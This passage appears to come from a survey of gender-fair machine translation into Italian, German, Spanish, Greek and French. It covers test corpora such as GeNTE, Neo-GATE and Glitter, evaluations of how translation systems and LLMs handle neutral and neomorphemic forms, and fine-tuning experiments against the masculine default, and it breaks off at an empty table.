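GeNTE is an English–Italian test set of 1,500 sentences from Europarl. Piergentili and colleagues designed it after a survey of how people perceive and use neutral language (*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, 2023). Each entry has an English source, the original gendered Italian translation and a neutral version. Professional translators wrote the neutral version by editing the original, so the two translations are otherwise nearly the same.

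Half the source sentences are ambiguous in gender and half are gendered. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili et al., 2024), a set of Italian language tasks that reuses the corpus, includes an ambiguous example with the phrase "those of us who are politicians". The original translation, "quelli di noi che sono politici", uses the masculine forms "quelli" (those) and "politici" (politicians). The neutral version is "chi di noi svolge attività politica" (whoever among us carries out political activity).

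The translators changed each sentence as much as needed to keep the meaning and make it fluent. The researchers also made sure that a neutral translation was possible for every person whose gender was ambiguous in the source, as Savoldi and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper on GeNTE. This avoids testing systems on impossible tasks, but the corpus provides little evidence about sentences that are hard to word neutrally.

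For mGeNTE, Savoldi and colleagues extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. They looked up the Europarl translations of GeNTE's English sentences and checked that each involved a gendered form in the new language. 987 sentences met this condition in all four languages. They found the remaining 513 for each new language with search patterns, using titles and pronouns such as "Mrs" and "him" to find gendered source sentences and words such as "deputy" to find ambiguous ones.

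The researchers then edited the sentences. Too few of the gendered sources were about women, so they changed many references to men into references to women. If a sentence mentioned people who needed different forms, the researchers rewrote it so that everyone needed the same one. They made 621 to 702 of these edits for each of the three new language pairs, about 60% of them to balance women and men.

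Because of this editing, each sentence needs either gendered or neutral translation throughout. Real sentences often mix the two. An Italian translation of "She thanked the pensioners", for example, would need a neutral phrase for the pensioners but a feminine form for any participle describing the woman. A system trained only on mGeNTE could learn to choose one treatment for the whole sentence.

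Linguists marked every gendered word in the original translations, and another annotator repeated the work on 200 sentences per language. The Dice coefficient measures their agreement. It is twice the number of words both marked, divided by their total number of marks, so 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.92 for Greek to 0.95 for German and Italian.

Three professional translators per language wrote the neutral versions from detailed guidelines. They received €25 an hour for Spanish and Greek and €35 for German. All three translated the same 200 sentences so that their wording could be compared. Even with the same guidelines, they produced identical neutral wording in only 9.3% of cases for German, 11% for Spanish and 14.9% for Greek. The figure for Italian was 13.5%.

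All 1,500 entries in each language have a neutral version, including the 750 with gendered sources. One gendered source is addressed to "Mr Schreyer", and its neutral Italian version drops "signor" (Mr) and replaces a masculine participle with a noun. Neutral versions of gendered sources help researchers test whether a scoring method can distinguish gendered from neutral text, but they are incorrect translations, so only the other 750 entries are suitable for training.

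### Neo-GATE

A corpus of neomorphemes, unlike one of neutral wording, has to deal with the many competing endings that writers use. Piergentili and colleagues avoided choosing one by putting placeholders in the Italian translations of their corpus, Neo-GATE. Its sentences come from GATE, an earlier test set whose English sources never state anyone's gender. GATE already had a masculine and a feminine Italian translation of each sentence, and a linguist added a third, with placeholders wherever the wording would show a person's gender.

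One source reads "The department chair said they might hire new professors". The masculine translation begins "Il direttore" (the director) and ends with "nuovi professori" (new professors). In the new version, a placeholder stands for the whole article "il", and others replace the endings of the noun and adjective. A program fills them with the chosen forms:

| Version | The chair | New professors |
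|---|---|---|
| Masculine | il direttore | nuovi professori |
| Feminine | la direttrice | nuove professoresse |
| Asterisk | l\* direttor\* | nuov\* professor\* |
| Schwa, with a separate plural | lə direttorə | nuovɜ professorɜ |

Articles, prepositions and similar words need their own placeholders because their forms do not always share a stem. For example, "il" and "la" (the) differ in more than their endings, and users have proposed both "lɜ" and "ɜ" as a plural article. Singular and plural also have separate placeholders, which the last row needs.

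Neo-GATE has 841 test sentences with 2,479 placeholders, and another 100 sentences for use as examples in prompts. A second linguist independently added placeholders to a random 15% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. The few disagreements were oversights, which the linguists corrected. Both linguists co-wrote the paper, so the score does not measure how well outsiders would agree.

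Once a user has chosen an ending, the placeholders also give every word a single gender-fair form, whereas a word can have several neutral wordings. But using ten different endings would only produce ten versions of the same 841 sentences, and a system would learn little from them about sentences with other content.

All the sources in Neo-GATE are ambiguous, so a system trained on it alone would get no examples that call for a masculine or feminine form. The corpus also has no sources that identify someone as non-binary. It uses neomorphemes for people of unknown gender, which is only one of the reasons people use them.

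### A German dictionary and its passages

The resources in *Building Bridges* began with a website where users collect gender-fair alternatives to German nouns. The researchers randomly selected 128 entries, then removed words that were already neutral, such as "Star", or had several meanings, such as "aid". For the remaining 115 nouns, one researcher added masculine, feminine, neutral and inclusive forms in the singular and plural, and translated each noun into English.

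*GeFMT* (Lardelli, Lauscher and Attanasio, 2024) lists the German forms "Pazifist", "Pazifistin", the neutral "Friedensbewegte" (person in the peace movement) and "der\*die Pazifist\*in" under "pacifist". A dictionary like this can supply consistent wording, but it does not show when to use each form or how to change the rest of the sentence.

To see the nouns in context, the researchers searched for their English plurals in Europarl and Wikipedia. They collected up to five passages per noun from each source, for a total of 358 single sentences from Europarl and 400 longer passages from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia passages include two sentences before the noun and one after it, where available. Each source had no match for about a third of the nouns. The researchers kept passages in which the noun's gender was ambiguous or the noun referred to a mixed-gender group.

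These 758 passages are English texts for testing systems and have no human-written gender-fair German translations. One researcher classified the forms in machine translations of some of them, and a second person checked part of this work. They agreed perfectly on plural nouns translated alone (kappa 1.00) and nearly perfectly on nouns in Wikipedia passages (0.954). This suggests people can classify German forms reliably, but it does not measure whether they would agree on how to write a gender-fair translation.

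Lardelli and two colleagues planned to fill this gap with GeFMT, a one-year project funded by the European Association for Machine Translation. An expert would rewrite machine translations using neutral wording, an inclusive character and one or two of the newer systems of endings. The three later worked with other researchers on Glitter, which carried out a similar plan with four translators.

### Glitter

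Glitter has 909 English passages, most of them four sentences long, with professionally edited German translations. Pranav and colleagues started from 115 plural nouns, including those in the earlier dictionary, and searched Wikipedia for passages that contain them. They kept passages with at least one gendered word, such as "she" or "mother", which might reveal the gender of the people mentioned. They added 112 passages from Wikipedia pages on queer topics.

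Few Wikipedia passages gave the gender after the noun, so the team asked GPT-4o to write more. Most of the generated passages described men and gave the gender clue in the same sentence as the noun. The team then edited them by hand to include more women and move some of the clues. Just under half of the final passages come from GPT-4o, and their simpler, more uniform style makes them a weaker substitute for natural text.

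The team also used an LLM to sort candidate passages into ambiguous and gendered ones. They tested two models on 115 passages they had labelled by hand and chose the better one, Qwen 2.5 72B. It still made many mistakes (kappa = 0.62), so people checked the selected passages. In the final set, 458 passages are ambiguous, 208 refer to men, 173 to women, and 67 to groups that explicitly include several genders.

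A commercial system, Tower Vesuvius, translated the passages into German. Four professional translators, paid €50 an hour, then corrected (post-edited) the output with as few changes as possible. If the source stated that the people were all women or all men, the translators used the corresponding form. For ambiguous sources and groups of several genders, they wrote three versions where possible, one with neutral wording, one with gender stars and one with "-ens" endings. This produced 1,785 translation pairs, though the data description in the paper's appendix gives 2,010.

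One passage describes how North Korean fiction portrays foreigners, especially Russians. The version with stars has "Ausländer\*innen, insbesondere Russ\*innen", and the "-ens" version has "Ausländens, insbesondere Russens". The neutral version has "das Ausland, insbesondere Russland" (foreign countries, especially Russia), which replaces the people with their countries. All three avoid the generic masculine, but only the first two keep the original meaning here.

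Post-editing is cheaper than translating from scratch and keeps the three versions similar enough to compare. However, a system trained on the post-edited translations would also learn Tower Vesuvius's translation patterns. The translators noticed that Tower Vesuvius often translated idioms literally, and a translator who makes minimal changes may leave German that is awkward but understandable.

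The focus on one noun per passage can also leave other masculine forms unchanged. In a passage about female musicians, the edited German correctly has "Musikerinnen", but it says the women inspire "unzählige aufstrebende Künstler" (countless aspiring artists), a generic masculine for artists of unknown gender. This doesn't affect a test of "Musikerinnen", but if the passage were used as training data, it would be an example of the masculine default that the corpus is supposed to counter.

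Glitter covers context and multiple gender-fair forms better than the other corpora, and it includes groups with non-binary members. However, its selected nouns are all plural, and it was not designed to train a system to translate a passage about one person who uses a particular pronoun.

### Binary pairs and gender annotations

Other corpora cover only part of what is needed. MT-GenEval, by Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022), contains English source texts that state whether a person is female or male, with translations into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Annotators rewrote sentences from Wikipedia with the opposite gender, so a woman "scarred by dour nuns" became a man scarred by "dour monks". Professional translators translated the original and then edited that translation to match the new version.

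MT-GenEval has 600 segments for testing and 2,400 for development, which includes improving systems. Each segment has two translations that differ only in words related to gender, so no other changes affect whether a system learns that difference. A further 1,100 sentences need an earlier sentence to determine the gender. The dataset could supply the gendered half of a training corpus, but it has no examples of ambiguous sources that should stay neutral or of non-binary people.

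*ConGA* is mainly a set of guidelines for marking gender word by word. Annotators tag English words for people as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and give each person a number. In the Italian translation, they tag only words that show gender, and give each word the number of the person it refers to. If a person tagged as ambiguous in English has no tagged word in Italian, the translation leaves that person's gender open.

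The numbers make it possible to follow one person through a sentence. One Italian machine translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" describes the same person with the feminine "asciutta" (dry) and the masculine "bravo" (good). Counting gendered words alone would give one feminine and one masculine word, without showing that both describe the same person.

A linguist applied the *ConGA* guidelines to an existing English–Italian dataset and tagged 1,559 English words, 909 of them as ambiguous. Because only one person annotated the data, agreement between annotators could not be measured. The Italian sentences are machine translations, so developers should not use them as correct examples. *ConGA* suggests using such annotations to make pairs of better and worse translations for fine-tuning, but someone would have to write the neutral translations that the dataset lacks.

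The guidelines could be more useful for annotating a random sample of an ordinary parallel corpus, which could provide the missing count of neutral translations. Annotators would still have to allow for the fact that Italian often omits the subject pronoun, so a sentence may leave gender open without any deliberate choice by the translator.

Frenda and colleagues also present GFL-it, a corpus of 2,170 Italian texts from the University of Brescia. Five paid experts marked 4,311 unfair gendered phrases and suggested alternatives, such as "le persone iscritte" (enrolled people) instead of "gli iscritti". The corpus has no English side, so it cannot be used directly to train a translation system. It could help train a rewriter that makes machine-translated Italian gender-fair.

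### Test sets as training data

The corpora differ in what they contain, and few have separate material for improving systems.

| Corpus | Languages | Size | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeNTE | English–Italian | 1,500 sentences | Gendered and neutral translations | Testing |
| mGeNTE, including GeNTE | English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek | 1,500 sentences per language | Gendered and neutral translations | Testing |
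| Neo-GATE | English–Italian | 841 test and 100 development sentences | Masculine, feminine and adjustable neomorpheme translations | Testing, with examples for prompts |
| *Building Bridges* | English–German | 115 nouns and 758 passages | Dictionary with four types of form; English passages | Testing |
| Glitter | English–German | 909 passages, 1,785 pairs | Up to three gender-fair versions, or one gendered version | Testing |
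| MT-GenEval | English into eight languages | 600 test and 2,400 development segments, plus 1,100 with context | Masculine and feminine translations | Testing and development |
| *ConGA* | English–Italian | 1,559 tagged English words | Tagged sources and machine translations | Measuring bias |

FBK, the Italian research institute that distributes mGeNTE, describes it as a benchmark, meaning a standard test for comparing systems. The corpus's licence allows anyone to reuse the data with credit, so a developer could train a system on it, but could then no longer use the same sentences to test whether the training had worked.

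A test should estimate how well a system handles sentences it has not seen. If a developer trains a system on the mGeNTE sentence about pensioners and its translation "le persone pensionate", the system may reproduce that translation in the test while still writing "i pensionati" in every other text. Its score would then rise without any general improvement. For the same reason, Savoldi and colleagues did not test systems on sentences they had used as examples in prompts. Published test sets can also end up in training data by accident, because LLM developers gather training text from the web.

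A developer who trains on part of a corpus and tests on the rest needs to keep all versions of a source on the same side of the split. Glitter has up to three translations of the same passage, and 987 of mGeNTE's sentences appear in four languages. If the pairs were split at random, a passage could appear with gender stars in the training data and with neutral wording in the test data.

The division would also make small corpora even smaller. mGeNTE has 750 ambiguous sentences for each language, about 0.05% as many as the 1.44 million English–French sentence pairs that Vanmassenhove and colleagues took from Europarl. For German, Glitter adds 525 ambiguous or mixed-gender passages, bringing the total to fewer than 1,300 English sources with gender-fair German translations, although some have several versions. Even the English–Polish corpus that Wróblewska and Żuk made for training is only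 about twice that size.

Rewriting an entire corpus by hand would be expensive. At mGeNTE's German rate of €35 an hour, and assuming a translator could neutralise 20 sentences an hour, 1,500 sentences would cost about €2,600 and 1.44 million would cost about €2.5 million. But many sentences contain no gendered references to people that need changing. If only one in ten required editing and a program could find them reliably, the cost for 1.44 million sentences would fall to about €250,000 for one language pair and one gender-fair form.

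## Tests of what current systems produce

Researchers have used several of these test sets to evaluate systems not trained specifically for gender-fair translation. The results for LLMs depend partly on whether and how the user asks for gender-fair language.

### Early tests

In *What about "em"?* (2023), Lauscher and colleagues tested how commercial translation systems handle neopronouns. According to Lardelli's summary, translation quality was much lower than with gendered pronouns, and the systems often copied the neopronoun unchanged into the translation. When they did translate it, they usually produced a masculine or feminine form.

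*Building Bridges* tests eight systems translating from English into German: Google Translate, DeepL, the neural models OPUS-MT (2020) and NLLB (2022), and the language models Flan-T5 (2022), GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 2 (2023). When the systems translated the 115 nouns one at a time in the singular, 93% to 96% of the results were masculine, 2% to 4% feminine and at most 2% gender-fair. In the plural, neutral forms rose to between 4% and 8%.

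The researchers then examined how GPT-3.5 and DeepL translated the nouns in 433 passages from Europarl and Wikipedia. About 85% of the forms were masculine and about 15% neutral. The researchers had picked these two because they produced the most non-masculine forms of the eight systems, so the other six would probably have done worse.

Most of the neutral forms were the usual German words, such as those for "travellers" and "relatives". Nearly every system translated "newcomer" as "Neuling", which is grammatically masculine but applies to anyone. This fits the frequency explanation, since systems produced neutral German where German writers already use it. The 15% figure therefore depends heavily on which nouns are in the test.

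### Translation without special instructions

The longer passages in Glitter show whether more context helps. Pranav and colleagues translated them with Tower Vesuvius in February 2025 and with EuroLLM 9B, an open LLM from December 2024, without asking either for gender-fair language. They classified by hand how each system translated the selected noun. The table shows the results as percentages. The remaining translations used other forms, reworded the noun or contained errors.

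| People in the source | System | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender not stated | Tower Vesuvius | 84.3 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Gender not stated | EuroLLM 9B | 84.3 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Several genders | Tower Vesuvius | 80.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Several genders | EuroLLM 9B | 83.9 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Women | Tower Vesuvius | 36.0 | 51.9 | 7.9 |
| Women | EuroLLM 9B | 46.6 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
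| Men | Tower Vesuvius | 92.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Men | EuroLLM 9B | 90.4 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

Stating that a group included several genders made almost no difference. The results for women are more surprising, because feminine nouns such as "Musikerinnen" are ordinary German and a shortage of gender-fair pairs can't explain why they are missing. One likely reason is that the clue to the gender is sometimes in another sentence. When the clue came after the sentence with the noun, 79% of Tower Vesuvius's translations and 85% of EuroLLM's were masculine, compared with 63% to 72% when it came earlier or in the same sentence. These figures include passages about men, so they are not error rates.

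Newer LLMs also favour the masculine when translating from Basque, a language without grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations. They tested 15 systems, including Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (September 2025). Every system favoured masculine forms in Spanish, and so did all those tested in French. All of these models were more than a year old by December 2026, so later models may behave differently.

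Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with employment statistics for the Basque Country, where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. Across the systems, masculine Spanish translations of "housekeeper" appeared about 24 times as often as the share of men in the job would predict. "Nurse" was the only occupation for which several systems consistently favoured the feminine, and the preference was slight.

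The systems used more feminine forms for occupations with more women. For Spanish, the correlation with the employment figures was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for the 2022 neural model NLLB and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a high correlation doesn't make the translations gender-fair, because any gendered form adds information that the Basque sentence lacks. The test also sorts translations only into masculine and feminine, so neutral wording earns no credit. Murillo and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek with reasoning off, and more reasoning might have changed the results.

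### Asking for neutral translations

Savoldi and colleagues tested five open LLMs from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen 2.5 72B. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) They explicitly instructed each model to use gendered language if the English sentence clearly states gender and neutral language if it doesn't, and gave it two sample translations of each kind. The model had to label each source sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it, so the labeling and the translation could be scored separately.

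The models' labels were mostly right. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed and wrong labels, ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1 when averaged over Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. The lowest score for a single language was 0.83, for Phi-4 in Greek. The models also consistently used the correct masculine or feminine forms when translating gendered sources.

The models did much worse at translating ambiguous sources neutrally. Many labelled a source as neutral and then wrote a gendered translation, often in more than half of cases. Only Qwen in Spanish and German and Phi-4 in German were clearly more consistent. The scoring was strict, since one gendered reference to a person made the whole sentence fail.

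Results were worst for Italian and Greek. The models' Greek was weaker in general, but their Italian scored almost as well for overall quality as their German. The number of gendered words, each of which is a chance for error, explains only part of the difference. The original translations of the ambiguous sentences average 2.9 gendered words per sentence in Italian and 1.8 in German, but the models did better in Spanish, which averages 2.6, than in Greek, which averages 2.3.

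The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Savoldi and colleagues tried adding two things to the prompt, an opening line that described the model as a specialist in gender-neutral language and guidelines such as using collective nouns and avoiding masculine forms for people in general. Neutral translation was most accurate with both additions and least accurate with neither. Larger models gained more from the additions, and without them Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

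In experiments with Glitter, prompting caused the opposite problem. Pranav and colleagues asked EuroLLM 9B, Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) and Qwen 2.5 72B to use gender-fair German where appropriate. The table shows how often the models used a masculine or feminine form when the passage stated the people's gender. In the three-step version, the model translated the passage, analysed its translation and then revised it.

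| Model | Basic request, Wikipedia passages | Basic request, generated passages | Three steps, Wikipedia passages | Three steps, generated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 81.7% | 82.4% | 68.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6% | 3.7% | 39.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 15.1% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 5.6% |

About 85% of these passages are about women only or men only, and the rest are about groups of several genders, so a perfect system would use gendered forms for about 85% of them. Gemma and Qwen scored far below this because they used gender-fair forms even for people whose gender the source states. EuroLLM scored about 82%, but this overstates how often it was right, because the measure also counts a masculine form for a group of women as gendered. EuroLLM also used gendered forms for most ambiguous passages.

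Qwen 2.5 72B kept stated genders in the mGeNTE test but removed most of them in the Glitter test. The prompts may explain the difference, since the mGeNTE prompt gave an explicit rule and examples of both kinds of translation. Glitter's gender clues are also harder to find because they can be in a different sentence. The topic of the passage also had an effect. Among passages with a stated gender, Gemma with the basic request used gendered forms in 12% of those on queer topics and 24% of the others, although the queer-topic group contains only 56 passages.

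In both tests, LLMs wrote gender-fair translations without additional training, so they have gender-fair vocabulary despite the shortage of gender-fair sentence pairs. But their output doesn't show why they often fail to use it. When a model labels a source as neutral and then writes the masculine "i pensionati", it may be because every neutral wording was less probable, or because the model never learned to connect the label with the words that should follow.

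### A non-binary character in a German novel

Most of these tests use English sources that leave gender open, but Lardelli studied how systems translate references to a non-binary character from German into Italian, using extracts from Hengameh Yaghoobifarah's novel *Schwindel* (2024). The character, Delia, uses the neopronoun "dey" (object form "demm"), and the novel writes nouns with an underscore, as in "Kellner_in" (server). Lardelli changed the extracts slightly so they contained every type of word he wanted to test.

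Between November 2025 and March 2026, 12 advanced translation students at the University of Padua worked on the extracts. For a 195-word extract, they each chose a neural system. Ten used DeepL, one used Google Translate and one used Reverso. For a 209-word extract, they wrote their own prompts for ChatGPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, which produced 16 translations in total. Lardelli classified how the raw output handled each word that needed gender-fair language.

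| Result | Neural systems (192 cases) | LLMs (225 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine form | 29.2% | 32.9% |
| Masculine form for one person | 11.5% | 0% |
| Generic masculine for a group | 6.3% | 0% |
| Subject pronoun left out | 33.9% | 16.0% |
| German word left in the text | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Neutral wording or repeated name | 0% | 9.3% |
| Schwa or asterisk | 0% | 13.8% |
| Invented pronoun | 0% | 4.0% |
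| Other | 10.4% | 4.0% |

The neural systems often avoided "dey" by leaving out the subject pronoun, as is usual in Italian, but this didn't always keep the sentence neutral. In 11 of the 12 translations, Delia has suffered from vertigo "fin da quando era bambina" (since she was a little girl), which has no subject pronoun but does have a feminine noun.

Where the neural systems left "Dey" in the Italian text, they capitalised it, perhaps because they processed it as a name. The participle next to it could still be feminine, as in "come se Dey ci fosse già saltata dentro" (as if Dey had already jumped in). The translation of "freak", which refers to the same character, was then masculine in all 12 versions. Lardelli attributes such switches to the systems translating one sentence at a time. Every system translated "Mitschüler_innen" (classmates) with the generic masculine "tutti i compagni".

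The LLMs never used the masculine, but they made Delia feminine in about a third of cases, which a simple preference for masculine words doesn't explain. The extract includes a kiss between Delia and Ava, and Lardelli suggests that the two names and the apparent lesbian romance outweighed the pronoun. Most of these errors were in object pronouns, where Italian has the least settled gender-fair forms. The LLMs made "demm" feminine in 48 of its 75 occurrences across the translations, as in "la baciò" (kissed her).

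Eleven of the 12 students asked for gender-inclusive or gender-neutral language, but none asked for the schwa or any other specific form. The LLMs nevertheless used the schwa 23 times. They also wrote some unusable words, including "fumatorə\*" (smoker), which has two gender-fair endings, and "fumator\*a", which keeps a feminine ending after the asterisk. They wrote "amantə" for "lovers", although the ordinary noun "amanti" already covers all genders. ChatGPT invented the pronouns "ley" and "lem", which blend Italian "lei" with German "dey" and "demm".

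The student who asked only for a translation received feminine or masculine forms, with one exception: "persona che fumava" (person who smoked) for "Kiffer_in" (pothead). The result suggests that the request made a difference, but it is a single case.

The table also makes the two kinds of system look more directly comparable than they are. Only the LLMs received instructions, and the two kinds translated different extracts, so the kiss could account for some of the additional feminine forms. Ten of the 12 neural translations came from DeepL, so the figures in that column are mostly repeated measurements of one system on one short text. Lardelli did all the classification himself, though he checked it again three weeks later.

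### Reasoning models and the wording of the source

*Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026) compared how two LLMs translated 272 Italian sentences from administrative and legal texts into German. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer, while DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) answers directly. The prompt called for non-binary language, so neutral wording and gender stars counted as correct, but paired masculine and feminine forms didn't.

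Each Italian sentence contained one gender-fair expression of a known type, making it possible to see how its wording affected the German translation. The table shows how often the expression's translation was non-binary, for seven of the 12 types and for all sentences together.

| Italian wording | Example | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired nouns | il lavoratore o la lavoratrice (the worker) | 50.0% | 75.0% |
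| Shortened pair | alunno/a (student) | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Paired pronouns | lei/lui (she/he) | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Noun with the same form for both genders | paziente (patient) | 36.7% | 80.0% |
| Collective noun | cittadinanza (citizenry) | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Schwa | lə lavoratorə (the worker) | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Asterisk | lavorator\* (worker) | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| All sentences | | 50.7% | 74.6% |

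Each type has only 20 to 30 sentences, so small differences between rows mean little. The Italian noun "paziente" (patient) applies to anyone, but a literal German translation has to choose between the masculine "Patient" and the feminine "Patientin". R1 more often replaced such nouns with a neutral German word or a form with a star, which plausibly explains the large gain for them. V3 even translated "la guida" (the guide), which can refer to a person of any gender, as the masculine "der Führer".

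Collective nouns were the easiest nouns for V3, probably because they tend to have neutral German equivalents. V3 often translated paired nouns as another pair. For example, it translated "il revisore o la revisora unica" (the sole auditor) with a long masculine and feminine phrase, while R1 wrote "die revisionsführende Person" (the person conducting the audit). The schwa could also cause mistranslation, as when "professionistə" (professional) became "Beruf" (profession).

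Reasoning didn't help R1 keep the rest of the sentence non-binary. Among translations with a non-binary key expression, 87.0% of V3's and 85.7% of R1's were non-binary throughout, a difference that is not statistically significant. R1 still wrote phrases such as "die Kandidat:in", which combines an inclusive noun with a feminine article. The annotation was stricter than in some other tests. For example, Di Natale and colleagues counted "Bürgerservice" (citizens' service) as masculine because it contains the masculine noun "Bürger".

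R1 produced far more non-binary translations than V3, although DeepSeek had not trained it specifically for gender-fair translation. More reasoning may therefore help a model make better use of what it has already learned. The comparison can't isolate this effect, because DeepSeek also gave R1 additional training to develop its reasoning. Every source sentence contained a gender-fair expression, so the scores may not apply to Italian texts that use only the generic masculine.

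### The masculine default without translation

If parallel corpora were the only cause of the masculine default, it should disappear when an LLM writes directly in French. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) tested this with six models: Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 8B from 2024, and Mistral Small 3 from January 2025. They gave the models questions and tasks in French that did not refer to particular people. A program then searched the answers for generic masculines such as "les étudiants" (the students), and GPT-4o mini checked whether each noun referred to a person in context.

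When the instruction contained no generic masculine, 27.57% of all answers contained one. This figure seems low because many answers don't mention people. Among answers that do, about 69% to 76% contained a generic masculine. When the instruction contained one, 78.55% of all answers did too.

Part of that increase occurs because a question about people is more likely to get an answer about people. Measuring generic masculines as a share of all nouns for people avoids this problem. That share was 54–59% after instructions without a generic masculine and 77–80% after instructions with one. The share of neutral nouns fell from 15–18% to 5–9%. As in the Italian–German test, the wording of the input affected the wording of the output.

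In every model, less than 1% of nouns for people had forms that visibly include all genders or both women and men. Llama 3 8B used the most of these forms, often by adding a feminine ending in brackets, as in "vendeur(euse)" (seller), but it sometimes added such endings incorrectly or to nouns for things. None of the models used neopronouns except to explain them. The most common gender-fair strategy was the neutral noun "personne" (person).

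In two collections of answers written by French speakers, generic masculines made up 61% and 65% of nouns for people, slightly more than in the models' answers, so the LLMs did not exaggerate the human tendency on this measure. The comparison is limited because one collection had only 311 question–answer pairs left after filtering and the other consisted of answers to questions from Wikipedia users. Doyen and Todirascu also acknowledge that their filters may have missed some masculine forms that referred to actual men.

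This test involves no translation, so the models don't need an English source to produce "les étudiants". Even if developers added a large gender-fair parallel corpus, LLMs would still learn mainly from ordinary French text, in which the generic masculine is common. Parallel data is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the masculine default in LLM translations, though it may contribute in LLMs trained partly on such data.

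The result is weaker evidence about neural translation systems, which learn their French mainly from the French side of parallel corpora. But the people who write and translate those texts follow the same conventions as other French writers. The shortage for both kinds of system may therefore be of gender-fair French in general, of which translations are only a small part.

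## Training experiments with small hand-made sets

Fine-tuning experiments can show whether gender-fair data would change a system's output, which tests of finished systems can't do because the training data stays the same. Researchers train an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples and compare its output before and after. If the masculine default comes from a lack of gender-fair examples, even a few hundred good ones should have some effect.

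### Balanced sentences about professions

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) further trained translation systems on a set of 388 sentences. They aimed for correct masculine and feminine forms, not neutral ones. Each sentence followed the pattern "The engineer finished her work", and each of 194 professions appeared once with "his" and once with "her". They machine-translated the sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew and checked the results by hand. Their German system had already been trained on 17.6 million sentence pairs, about 45,000 for each sentence they added.

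The systems were tested on WinoMT, whose sentences mention two people but have a pronoun for only one. For "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty", the original German system made the developer masculine ("den Entwickler") and also translated "she" as "er" (he).

A higher score could mean only that a system had memorised feminine forms for the professions in the test. Saunders and Byrne therefore made another set of 388 sentences without those professions, filling the gaps with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". A follow-up study by Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, reports that this set raised accuracy from 60.1% to 82.3% for German and from 49.6% to 66.3% for Spanish after only 64 training steps. BLEU on ordinary text fell by 0.3 and 0.1 points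 respectively.

The original corpus most likely already contained forms such as "Ärztin" (female doctor), and fine-tuning on the 388 sentences changed when the systems used them. Saunders and Byrne also fine-tuned on larger sets of ordinary sentences, including some with automatically swapped genders, but these gave smaller and less consistent gains after much longer training.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

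A network uses the same weights, or parameters, for every sentence, so when fine-tuning changes them to fit "finished her work", translations of unrelated sentences can get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. General translation quality fell when Saunders and Byrne simply continued training on their 388 sentences. The losses reported above are small because a remedy was used.

Some researchers mix ordinary sentence pairs into the fine-tuning data. According to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Costa-jussà and de Jorge did this in 2020 when they fine-tuned on natural sentences balanced by gender.

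Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) instead adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for ordinary translation:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L is the usual training loss, θⱼᴮ is the value of weight j in the original model, and θⱼ is its value during fine-tuning. Fⱼ, estimated from the original data, measures how strongly the loss depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If F is 100 times as large for one weight as for another, the first weight can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty. EWC preserved more of the general translation quality, but a strong penalty limited the improvement in gender accuracy.

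Lattice rescoring avoids this conflict by keeping both models. The original system produces the translation, and the fine-tuned model can change only the gender of words in that translation, as in the later decoding experiments with "el médico" and "la médica". With this method, Saunders and Byrne improved WinoMT accuracy by up to 30% with no loss of BLEU. The method also worked on the output of commercial online systems, which outsiders cannot retrain.

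### Gender that spreads to other people

The WinoMT score covers only the person the pronoun refers to. Saunders and colleagues also checked the other person, whose gender the sentence does not state. After fine-tuning on the 388 sentences, the system gave this person the pronoun's gender far more often than before. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", for example, it might translate both "developer" and "designer" as feminine.

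The other person in the sentence matched the pronoun's gender more often than the person it referred to did, perhaps because the other person comes first in about two thirds of the test sentences. Every training sentence mentioned only one person, so the systems never had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Their higher accuracy therefore overstates what they learned.

Saunders and colleagues then tagged each profession in the English sentences as masculine, feminine or neutral. They compared sentences about one person with sentences about two people who had different tags. They also tried bare lists, such as "the trainer, the choreographer", with a tag on each noun. The table shows the percentage accuracy for the right person and the percentage-point change in how often the other person received the same gender. All results use lattice rescoring.

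| Fine-tuning examples | German, right person | German, other person | Spanish, right person | Spanish, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
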